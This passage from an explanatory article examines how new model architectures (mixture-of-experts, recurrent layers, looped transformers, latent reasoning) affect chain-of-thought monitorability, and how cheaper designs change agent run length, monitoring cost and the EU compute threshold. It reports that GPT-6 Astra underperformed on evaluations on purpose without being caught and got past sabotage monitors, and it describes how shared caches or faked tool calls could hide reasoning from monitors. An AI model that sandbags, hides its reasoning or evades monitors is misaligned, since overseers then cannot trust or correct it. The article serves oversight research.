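Real mixture-of-experts models aren't always shallower than dense ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, while the dense Qwen3-4B, with a similar number of active parameters, has 36. DeepMind's conclusion is more plausible for models of equal total size, because experts give developers the option of increasing capacity without adding layers. Kimi K3 stores 27 times as many weights as it uses on each token. If the fourth-root trend held that far, a dense model that used all of K3's weights would be about 2.3 times as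 deep as a standard transformer with K3's active size.

### Recurrent layers and Kimi K3

Recurrent layers look much worse at first, because an opaque path can follow their state through the whole text, one token at a time. For recurrent networks in general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a bound proportional to

(L + T) × log D

where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the width. With a million tokens, the number of layers hardly matters. If this bound described Kimi K3's recurrent layers, the model could in principle carry out a million dependent steps without writing any of them down.

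Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless find that Mamba and delta-rule layers add only moderate depth. The two results are compatible because the layers in current hybrids have a simpler update than recurrent networks in general. In the one-number Mamba layer from the previous section, suppose one token halves the state and adds 3, and the next multiplies it by 0.2 and adds 1. Together they multiply the state by 0.1 and add 1.6. This combined rule has the same form as the two it replaces, and software can compute it without knowing the state. The software can therefore combine the rules for all the tokens in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, covering a million tokens in 20 rounds.

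This shortcut works only if the numbers a token applies to the state don't depend on the state. In Mamba and delta-rule layers, they depend only on the layer's input. A classic recurrent network applies a nonlinear function to the state at every token, so the combined effect of many tokens has no such short form, and DeepMind's bound applies.

Serving software updates a hybrid's state one token at a time. This doesn't increase the hybrid's depth, just as adding a million numbers one by one is no deeper a calculation than adding them in pairs.

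The delta rule needs more depth than Mamba's update because each token multiplies the state by a matrix. Combining two 128-by-128 matrices takes about eight steps, so the 20 rounds needed for a million tokens take about 160 steps, while attention needs 20 steps to average over the same tokens. By this rough count, a delta-rule layer is two to three times as deep as an attention layer at that length.

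About three quarters of K3's layers use a form of this rule, so K3 has much more depth per layer than standard transformers. Sheffield and colleagues consider this somewhat concerning for monitoring, though probably less so than if Moonshot had reached the same depth by stacking more layers. A plausible reason is that the extra steps only combine updates to a memory, while an extra layer can apply newly learned nonlinear functions to the result.

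Moderate extra depth can still matter. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that transformers whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the context length can track a changing state and determine whether two points in a network are connected, two problems that underlie multi-step reasoning. A hybrid might therefore do some intermediate steps internally that a standard transformer of the same size would have to write out. There appears to be no published test of whether this makes K3's chain of thought less informative.

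### Why DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure is misleading

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no recurrent layers, but its NLS depth is also unusually high. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a normalisation routine called Sinkhorn–Knopp, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a small table. Each run has a depth of 100, so together they contribute

61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200

The routine works on 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so no plan or inference could take place inside it. Sheffield and colleagues therefore treat the high figure as a flaw in their definition, which counts a step in a trivial calculation the same as a step in a large learned one. They suggest a better measure might weight paths by how much computation happens along them.

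When Sheffield and colleagues ignore the routine, the longest remaining path is only 25 percent shorter, because it runs through other operations in parallel with the routine. Since the total depth was at least 12,200, the remaining depth is over 9,000, well above the 5,429 calculated earlier for a plain transformer with the same number of layers.

Some of the excess may come from sparse attention, because the layer has to find the 1,024 highest scores among 250,000 entries, which takes many rounds of comparison. It then averages over about 1,150 selected entries and recent tokens, which takes 11 steps, compared with 20 for a full million tokens. The comparisons are also poorly suited to hiding a plan, although the indexer that produces the scores has learned weights.

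### Looped transformers and latent reasoning

The increases in K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are small compared with what two other designs allow. A looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026 that passes each token through its 22 layers twice. It does as much computation as a 44-layer model but stores the weights of only 22. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model, lets the person running it loop four of its eight layers up to 64 times.

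The recurrence in a looped model runs through the layers, not along the text as in Mamba or K3. The model does more computation before each token but can still write out a chain of thought, although press coverage has sometimes implied that it can't.

Latent reasoning can leave even more unwritten. COCONUT feeds the last layer's vector straight back into the first layer, so the model can reason for many steps without choosing a token. A more recent design, the full-bandwidth transformer, writes tokens as usual but also passes the last layer's vector to the next token's computation. Its depth is high even though it writes readable text, because information can get from the last layer to the first without passing through that text.

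The table shows the scale of the differences for a model with 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and a million tokens of context.

| Design | Longest opaque path | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One pass through the layers | 5,400 |
| All layers looped twice | Two passes | 10,900 |
| Latent reasoning for 1,000 steps | 1,000 passes | 5.4 million |
| Recurrent layers with a nonlinear update | One step per token | 13 million |

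No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, according to Sheffield and colleagues. A switch to latent reasoning would therefore stand out, even if the measure is off by a factor of two for a model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Developers have good reasons to want this kind of depth. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) points out that looping adds computation without using more memory or context. It also suggests that models may reason in more complex ways if they don't have to put their thoughts into words. Leaving that reasoning unwritten would also make the models harder to monitor.

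Limiting the number of loops per token doesn't always limit the depth of unwritten reasoning. In *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, MBaert (2026) considers a model that makes ten loops per token but whose loops share cache space for only five, so that loop 6 overwrites the entries from loop 1. The next token's first loop then reads what the previous token's sixth loop computed. The chain of computation grows by five loops with every token and could reach 50,000 loops over 10,000 tokens. The written tokens could be meaningless filler while the reasoning passes through the cache.

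Sheffield and colleagues agree that depth would grow in proportion to the number of tokens if loops shared a cache. Huginn's developers described a shared cache of this kind. Nanbeige's developers tried one, found that the model performed worse, and released the version with separate caches.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth. OpenAI has not officially confirmed the design. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

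Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and says this may largely limit the risk of evasion to tasks that need less reasoning. One would expect this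 limit in a model that still has to write out long chains of steps.

Raschka doubts that looping caused the decline in monitorability. He thinks Astra probably uses some form of looping, but points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation just as adding ordinary layers does. He notes that the decline is mostly associated with shorter, less informative chains of thought, and that more capable models tend to write less because they make fewer mistakes. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80 percent more tokens than the larger Sol at similar performance, and few people worry that Sol is much harder to interpret.

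The comparison of Luna and Sol shows that chains of thought can get shorter without looping. It doesn't show that the shorter ones are equally informative, since Raschka did not compare how well monitors work on the two models. Length also doesn't seem to explain the whole decline in Astra's monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as finding significantly lower monitorability across most output lengths. If Astra only wrote less, its chains of thought should be about as informative as Sol's of the same length.

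Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is also consistent with a substantial change in depth from Astra's predecessor. Sheffield and colleagues think it is plausible that OpenAI's models just before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. At the rate they project for standard transformers, such an increase would take three to six years. They say it is unclear why Astra is less monitorable, but that greater depth could be a significant part of the cause.

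MBaert gave Astra and other models long chains of simple arithmetic, such as adding two variables and then subtracting a third, and required them to answer without writing any reasoning. The longest chain Astra could solve half the time was about four times as long as Sol's and seven times as long as GPT-4's. Astra may have partly guessed the results from statistical patterns, so MBaert also tried operations that make guessing harder. With those, Astra's lead over the other models was roughly threefold.

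MBaert concludes that the depth of the computation graph, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor guide to silent reasoning. But a small difference in depth might have a large effect. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent …*, an analysis of the reports, cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without a chain of thought. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the length by about six, close to the sevenfold gap between Astra and GPT-4. The match may be a coincidence. The estimate comes from different tasks and its exact value is uncertain, and Astra and GPT-4 also differ in almost every other way.

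According to the same analysis, there is no reason to worry more about a looped model than about an ordinary one of equal depth, except that the number of loops is easy to raise later. A deeper ordinary model takes longer to train from the start, whereas a developer could train a looped model mostly with few loops and then run it with many. Huginn could use 64 loops even though it was rarely trained with that many.

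So far, though, larger looped models have tended to use fewer loops. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, the largest published looped model at 20 billion parameters, uses only two. Nanbeige's developers found that using more than two loops brought little improvement and made training slower and less stable.

Monitors may also be able to read the model's intermediate predictions between loops. A commenter on the analysis decoded Ouro's output after every loop and found that the predicted token stayed the same in more than 95 percent of cases. Monitors could focus on the remaining tokens, where the extra loops changed the prediction, although they couldn't tell from the change alone why it happened.

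OpenAI could test Raschka's explanation directly. If Astra is looped and can run with different numbers of loops, the company could give it the same tasks at each setting and measure how much a monitor learns from chains of thought of equal length. If monitorability fell as the number of loops increased, that would suggest that depth is a cause. If it stayed equally low at every setting, training would be the more likely cause.

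### What depth leaves out

Depth measures how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, and a model may do far less. Two models with the same architecture have the same depth even if one explains every step and the other has learned to leave out anything incriminating. Astra's greater control over its chain of thought could be a change in behavior without a change in depth. In earlier work, OpenAI found that larger models had more of this control, but that it decreased with longer reasoning and additional post-training. OpenAI concluded that it was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. Of these influences, only model size would affect NLS depth.

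Low depth still gives some protection whatever a model has learned. If a harmful plan takes more dependent steps than the model can do silently, it has to write out some of the reasoning. High depth removes this protection, but it doesn't mean that the model will hide anything. Depth is therefore more useful for ruling out long hidden reasoning than for predicting how open a given model will be.

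The protection a given depth provides depends on the length of the shortest dangerous plan. The analysis of Astra's design argues that the Hugging Face attack should lower estimates of this length. The models in that attack faked tool calls, and an agent that faked a few calls unnoticed could use them to hide the rest of its reasoning. Its guess is that twice GPT-4's depth is too little to devise such a strategy silently, but that 10 or 20 times might be enough. A commenter on the analysis objected that OpenAI had not meaningfully monitored the models, so they never had to get past a monitor. The author agreed but maintained that the attack had revealed a simpler strategy than those considered before.

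Researchers can also measure silent reasoning directly by giving models tasks and forbidding a chain of thought. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and colleagues) expresses the results as task lengths. It projects that, if trends continue, by 2030 models could do the equivalent of 25 minutes of reasoning without writing it down, even without a switch to latent reasoning.

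Such tests come closer than depth to measuring what monitors need to know, but they have problems that depth avoids. A model may perform below its ability, deliberately or not, when it can't write out its reasoning. Fine-tuning it to do its best could teach it new abilities. The tests also require a finished model, while a developer can calculate depth when deciding whether to train one.

### Proposals to disclose depth

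For open-weight models, anyone can calculate depth from the published design. For the leading American models, outsiders depend on statements like Pachocki's. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't turn "within a factor of two" into a number. MBaert adds that the statement doesn't specify whether the depth is for one token or for a whole answer. If loops shared a cache, the depth for one token could be small while the depth for a whole answer grew without limit.

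Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report depth regularly and have outsiders verify it. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes used only internally. Companies would publish their method and also apply it to open-weight models. They could then state their own figures as multiples that anyone could interpret, such as 1.8 times the depth of Gemma 3 27B.

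The verifiers may not need to see the architecture. Redwood Research suggests that interviews with employees, together with a way for staff to report false statements to the verifier, could be enough. It also proposes two disclosures to cover what depth does not measure. Companies would share the results of tests in which they train or prompt a model to hide its reasoning, and let independent experts run their own tests. They would also publish a policy explaining which architectures they consider risky and what evidence would persuade them to use one anyway.

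The proposal would require companies to reveal some trade secrets, and a single depth figure could mislead, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's does. Sheffield and colleagues reply that a company in DeepSeek's position could explain the anomaly by disclosing only how much computation the routine uses and how many learned weights it has.

Depth would also fail to reflect some changes in how agents communicate. If many looped or latent-reasoning agents began to exchange internal vectors instead of text, far more reasoning would go unwritten, even though the longest path might hardly grow. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to disclose separately whether their agents share internal states, stored memories or parts of a cache.

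## What lower cost itself changes

Many of the safety effects that researchers have looked for in these designs are small, untested or also present in dense models. The designs may mainly change cost, but cost influences how long developers let agents run and how closely they check them. It also affects which models fall under stricter rules and who can study them.

### How much the designs save

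The table gives developers' figures for a context of one million tokens. The DeepSeek figures come from *DeepSeek-V4*, and the M3 figures come from a diagram that a MiniMax manager posted before the model's release. Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) explains the diagram.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro against V3.2 | 27% of the computation per token, 10% of the KV cache |
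| DeepSeek-V4-Flash against V3.2 | 10% of the computation per token, 7% of the KV cache |
| MiniMax M3 against M2 | 9.7 times faster reading, 15.6 times faster generation |
| MiniMax's test model, sparse against full attention | 14.2 times faster reading, 7.6 times faster generation |

Only the last row isolates the effect of changing attention. M3 is larger than M2, and V4-Pro has more active parameters than V3.2, so those rows reflect several changes at once. In the test model, Lai and colleagues at MiniMax cut the computation for attention by a factor of 28.4, which is about twice the gain in reading speed and nearly four times the gain in generation speed. DeepSeek's percentages also count an operation on low-precision numbers as less than a full operation.

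Newer models need even less memory and computation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the main part of the model's cache takes 890 bytes per token, or less than a gigabyte for a million-token conversation. Computation per generated token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

### Longer agent runs

An agent's context grows with every step because the software appends each tool result to the conversation. With full attention, the model compares each new token with all the earlier text, so a run ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much computation for attention. V4.1-Flash's computation per token stays nearly flat as the context grows, so the longer run needs little more than ten times as much computation in total.

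Developers are already using the lower cost to run and train models on longer tasks. Moonshot describes a 48-hour autonomous run in which K3 designed and verified a small chip. NVIDIA's description of M3, quoted by SemiAnalysis, lists coding tasks of eight hours or more among the model's intended uses. Moonshot also trained K3 by reinforcement learning on agent tasks with up to a million tokens of context, which would have cost far more with full attention in every layer. Moonshot believes this training makes K3 too proactive. If so, the architecture contributed indirectly by making the training affordable.

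Longer runs also give an agent more chances to do something wrong before a person looks at its work. Suppose each action has an independent 1 in 5,000 chance of overstepping the agent's instructions. The chance of at least one such action is 0.4 percent in a task of 20 actions and 33 percent in a run of 2,000. The real rate might also rise during a run if the agent loses track of its instructions once they are far back in its context.

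Models can now process long contexts with less compute, and this has also changed what they keep. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, when a conversation involves tools, V4 retains all its earlier reasoning after a new user message, whereas V3.2 discarded it. This helps an agent stick to a plan, but it could also help a malicious instruction persist once the agent has repeated it in its reasoning.

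### Cheaper monitoring

The same savings make it cheaper to have a second model read everything an agent does. As a rough guide to the cost, Moonshot's prices for K3 per million tokens are $3 for new input, $0.30 for input already cached on its servers, and $15 for output.

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each adds 10,000 tokens to the conversation, 2,000 from the agent and 8,000 from its tools. A monitor, also running on K3, writes a 200-token verdict each time it checks the transcript.

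| | New input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $2.40 | $14.85 | $3.00 | $20.25 |
| Monitor, after every step | $3.00 | $14.85 | $0.30 | $18.15 |
| Monitor, once at the end | $3.00 | none | under $0.01 | $3.00 |

Checking every step nearly doubles the cost of the run. Without the cache discount, it would cost about $152. A single check at the end adds only 15 percent, but it comes too late to stop a harmful action. A developer could also use a smaller monitor, such as V4.1-Flash. It suits the job unusually well because a monitor mostly reads, and the model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading, compared with 16 billion when writing.

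However, cheap monitors may have the same weaknesses as cheap agents. A monitor with sparse attention could fail to select the one incriminating line in a million-token transcript. Giving it the transcript in short pieces would avoid this, but the monitor could then miss a connection between two distant events. Human review also doesn't get cheaper. If one harmless run in 1,000 triggers a false alarm, a company that expands from 10,000 runs a day to 100,000 has to investigate about 100 false alarms a day instead of 10.

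### The EU's training threshold

Efficient designs also complicate laws that use training computation to identify the most capable models. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation is greater than 10²⁵ operations (ai-act-law.eu). The EU amended the Act in 2026 to address problems such as missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), but it appears to have left this threshold unchanged.

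A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. An open-source model above the threshold loses its exemption from some documentation duties. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

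The usual estimate of training computation is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Running the model on a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, N should be the number of active parameters, because experts that don't run do no arithmetic. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which gives

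6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴

The table compares this with a dense model of the same total size trained on the same number of tokens, and does the same for two smaller DeepSeek models. It leaves out V4.1-Flash's lookup tables.

| Model | Training tokens | With active parameters | Dense model of the same total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
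| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

By this estimate, all three models are below the threshold, though V4-Pro is only 3 percent below it. Their dense equivalents would all be well above it. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, half as many as V4-Pro was trained on.

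Mixture-of-experts isn't a loophole in itself, because the threshold is a proxy for capability, and a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would presumably be more capable than V4-Pro if it trained on the same text. The problem for the threshold is that developers keep getting more capability from each operation. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash's base model roughly matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with less than half the estimated training computation. It credits both parameter efficiency and better training data, so the architecture explains only part of the gain.

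### What the estimate omits

V4-Pro's margin of 3 percent is equivalent to about one trillion more training tokens, and computation that the formula omits could use it up. The formula counts the multiplications by the model's weights during pretraining, but not the comparisons between tokens in attention. It also omits the training after pretraining, when DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

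Not all of that work counts under the Act. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that isn't public, even samples the developer discards. They exclude the computation used to train "parent" models for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. DeepSeek could therefore argue that training its specialists doesn't count, although training the final model to imitate them does. The guidelines also exclude failed experiments and safety evaluations. They count all operations equally regardless of numerical precision, unlike DeepSeek's efficiency figures.

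The Commission gives the formula only for dense transformers and defines N as the total number of parameters. Applying that definition to V4-Pro would put it at 32 times the threshold. For other designs, the Commission's general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, so the result depends on active parameters.

Developers may also report an estimate accurate to within 30 percent. If the estimate is 9.7 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.26 × 10²⁵. The published numbers therefore can't show whether V4-Pro is above or below the threshold.

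### Whether to move the line

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower it, since a given capability now takes less computation, but the number of large models is a reason to raise it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, concludes that regulators will have to cope with many qualifying models or raise such thresholds over time. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update even though experts and EU governments had urged one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

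Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would shorten the list, but it would leave V4-Pro a factor of ten below it. No single number can solve both problems. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only to find models that deserve a closer look, and adding other measures as the technology changes. The Commission can already designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but it would have to test the model, which takes more work than checking its training compute.

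### Memory and outside research

Dividing a model into experts saves computation but not memory. The router may pick any expert for the next token, so serving software normally keeps all of them loaded. At four bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take about 1.5 terabytes, including the scale factors stored with them. A dense model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would take about 55 gigabytes and fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU. K3 needs at least 19 such GPUs for its weights alone, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators to serve it efficiently.

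Few academic groups have that much hardware to themselves. There appears to be no survey of what outside safety researchers can run, so the best evidence is their choice of models. Studies of refusal, unlearning and expert specialisation have mostly used models such as OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B takes about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which fits on one GPU. K3 is over 90 times its size. Memory may not be the only reason for these choices, since small models also have more tools available, such as published autoencoders. The fine-tuning experiments on emergent misalignment included a model with 671 billion parameters, but they measured its answers, not its routing.

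Memory is often a bigger obstacle than computation. Running the 5.6 billion tokens needed to train transcoders for K3's experts would take roughly 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, excluding attention. This would take about ten hours on 64 H100 GPUs at half their peak speed. A group that could rent such a cluster for a day could therefore collect the data, but it would still have to store and analyse it.

Retraining the model is much harder. Fine-tuning all the weights ordinarily takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 45 terabytes for K3, to hold the weights, their gradients and the optimiser state. Researchers can avoid most of this by training only small added matrices or a few chosen experts, but then they can't reproduce experiments that changed all the weights, such as the refusal training of OLMoE.

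Testing K3's behaviour, by contrast, is cheap. At Moonshot's prices, 10,000 test prompts of 200 tokens each, with answers of 1,000 tokens, would cost about $156. But these tests don't show the model's internals. Low prices and large weight files therefore favour research on the largest models' behaviour over research on their internals.

### Copying and private use

Large weight files also hinder people who want to misuse a model. Someone who wanted to strip out K3's refusals and run it privately would need the same hardware as a safety researcher. If a model's weights are not public, their size also makes them slower to steal. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying 1.5 terabytes takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes, while copying 55 gigabytes takes about 7 minutes. The longer transfer gives a company more time to notice the theft, but this only helps if the company is monitoring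 for it.

This protection is limited for open weights, because only one person has to modify the model and host it for others. It also weakens as smaller models catch up. V4-Pro's weights would take about 850 gigabytes at four bits per weight, too much for a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. V4.1-Flash, released five months later with a comparable base model, would fit on that server because its weights would take about 400 gigabytes, including its lookup tables.
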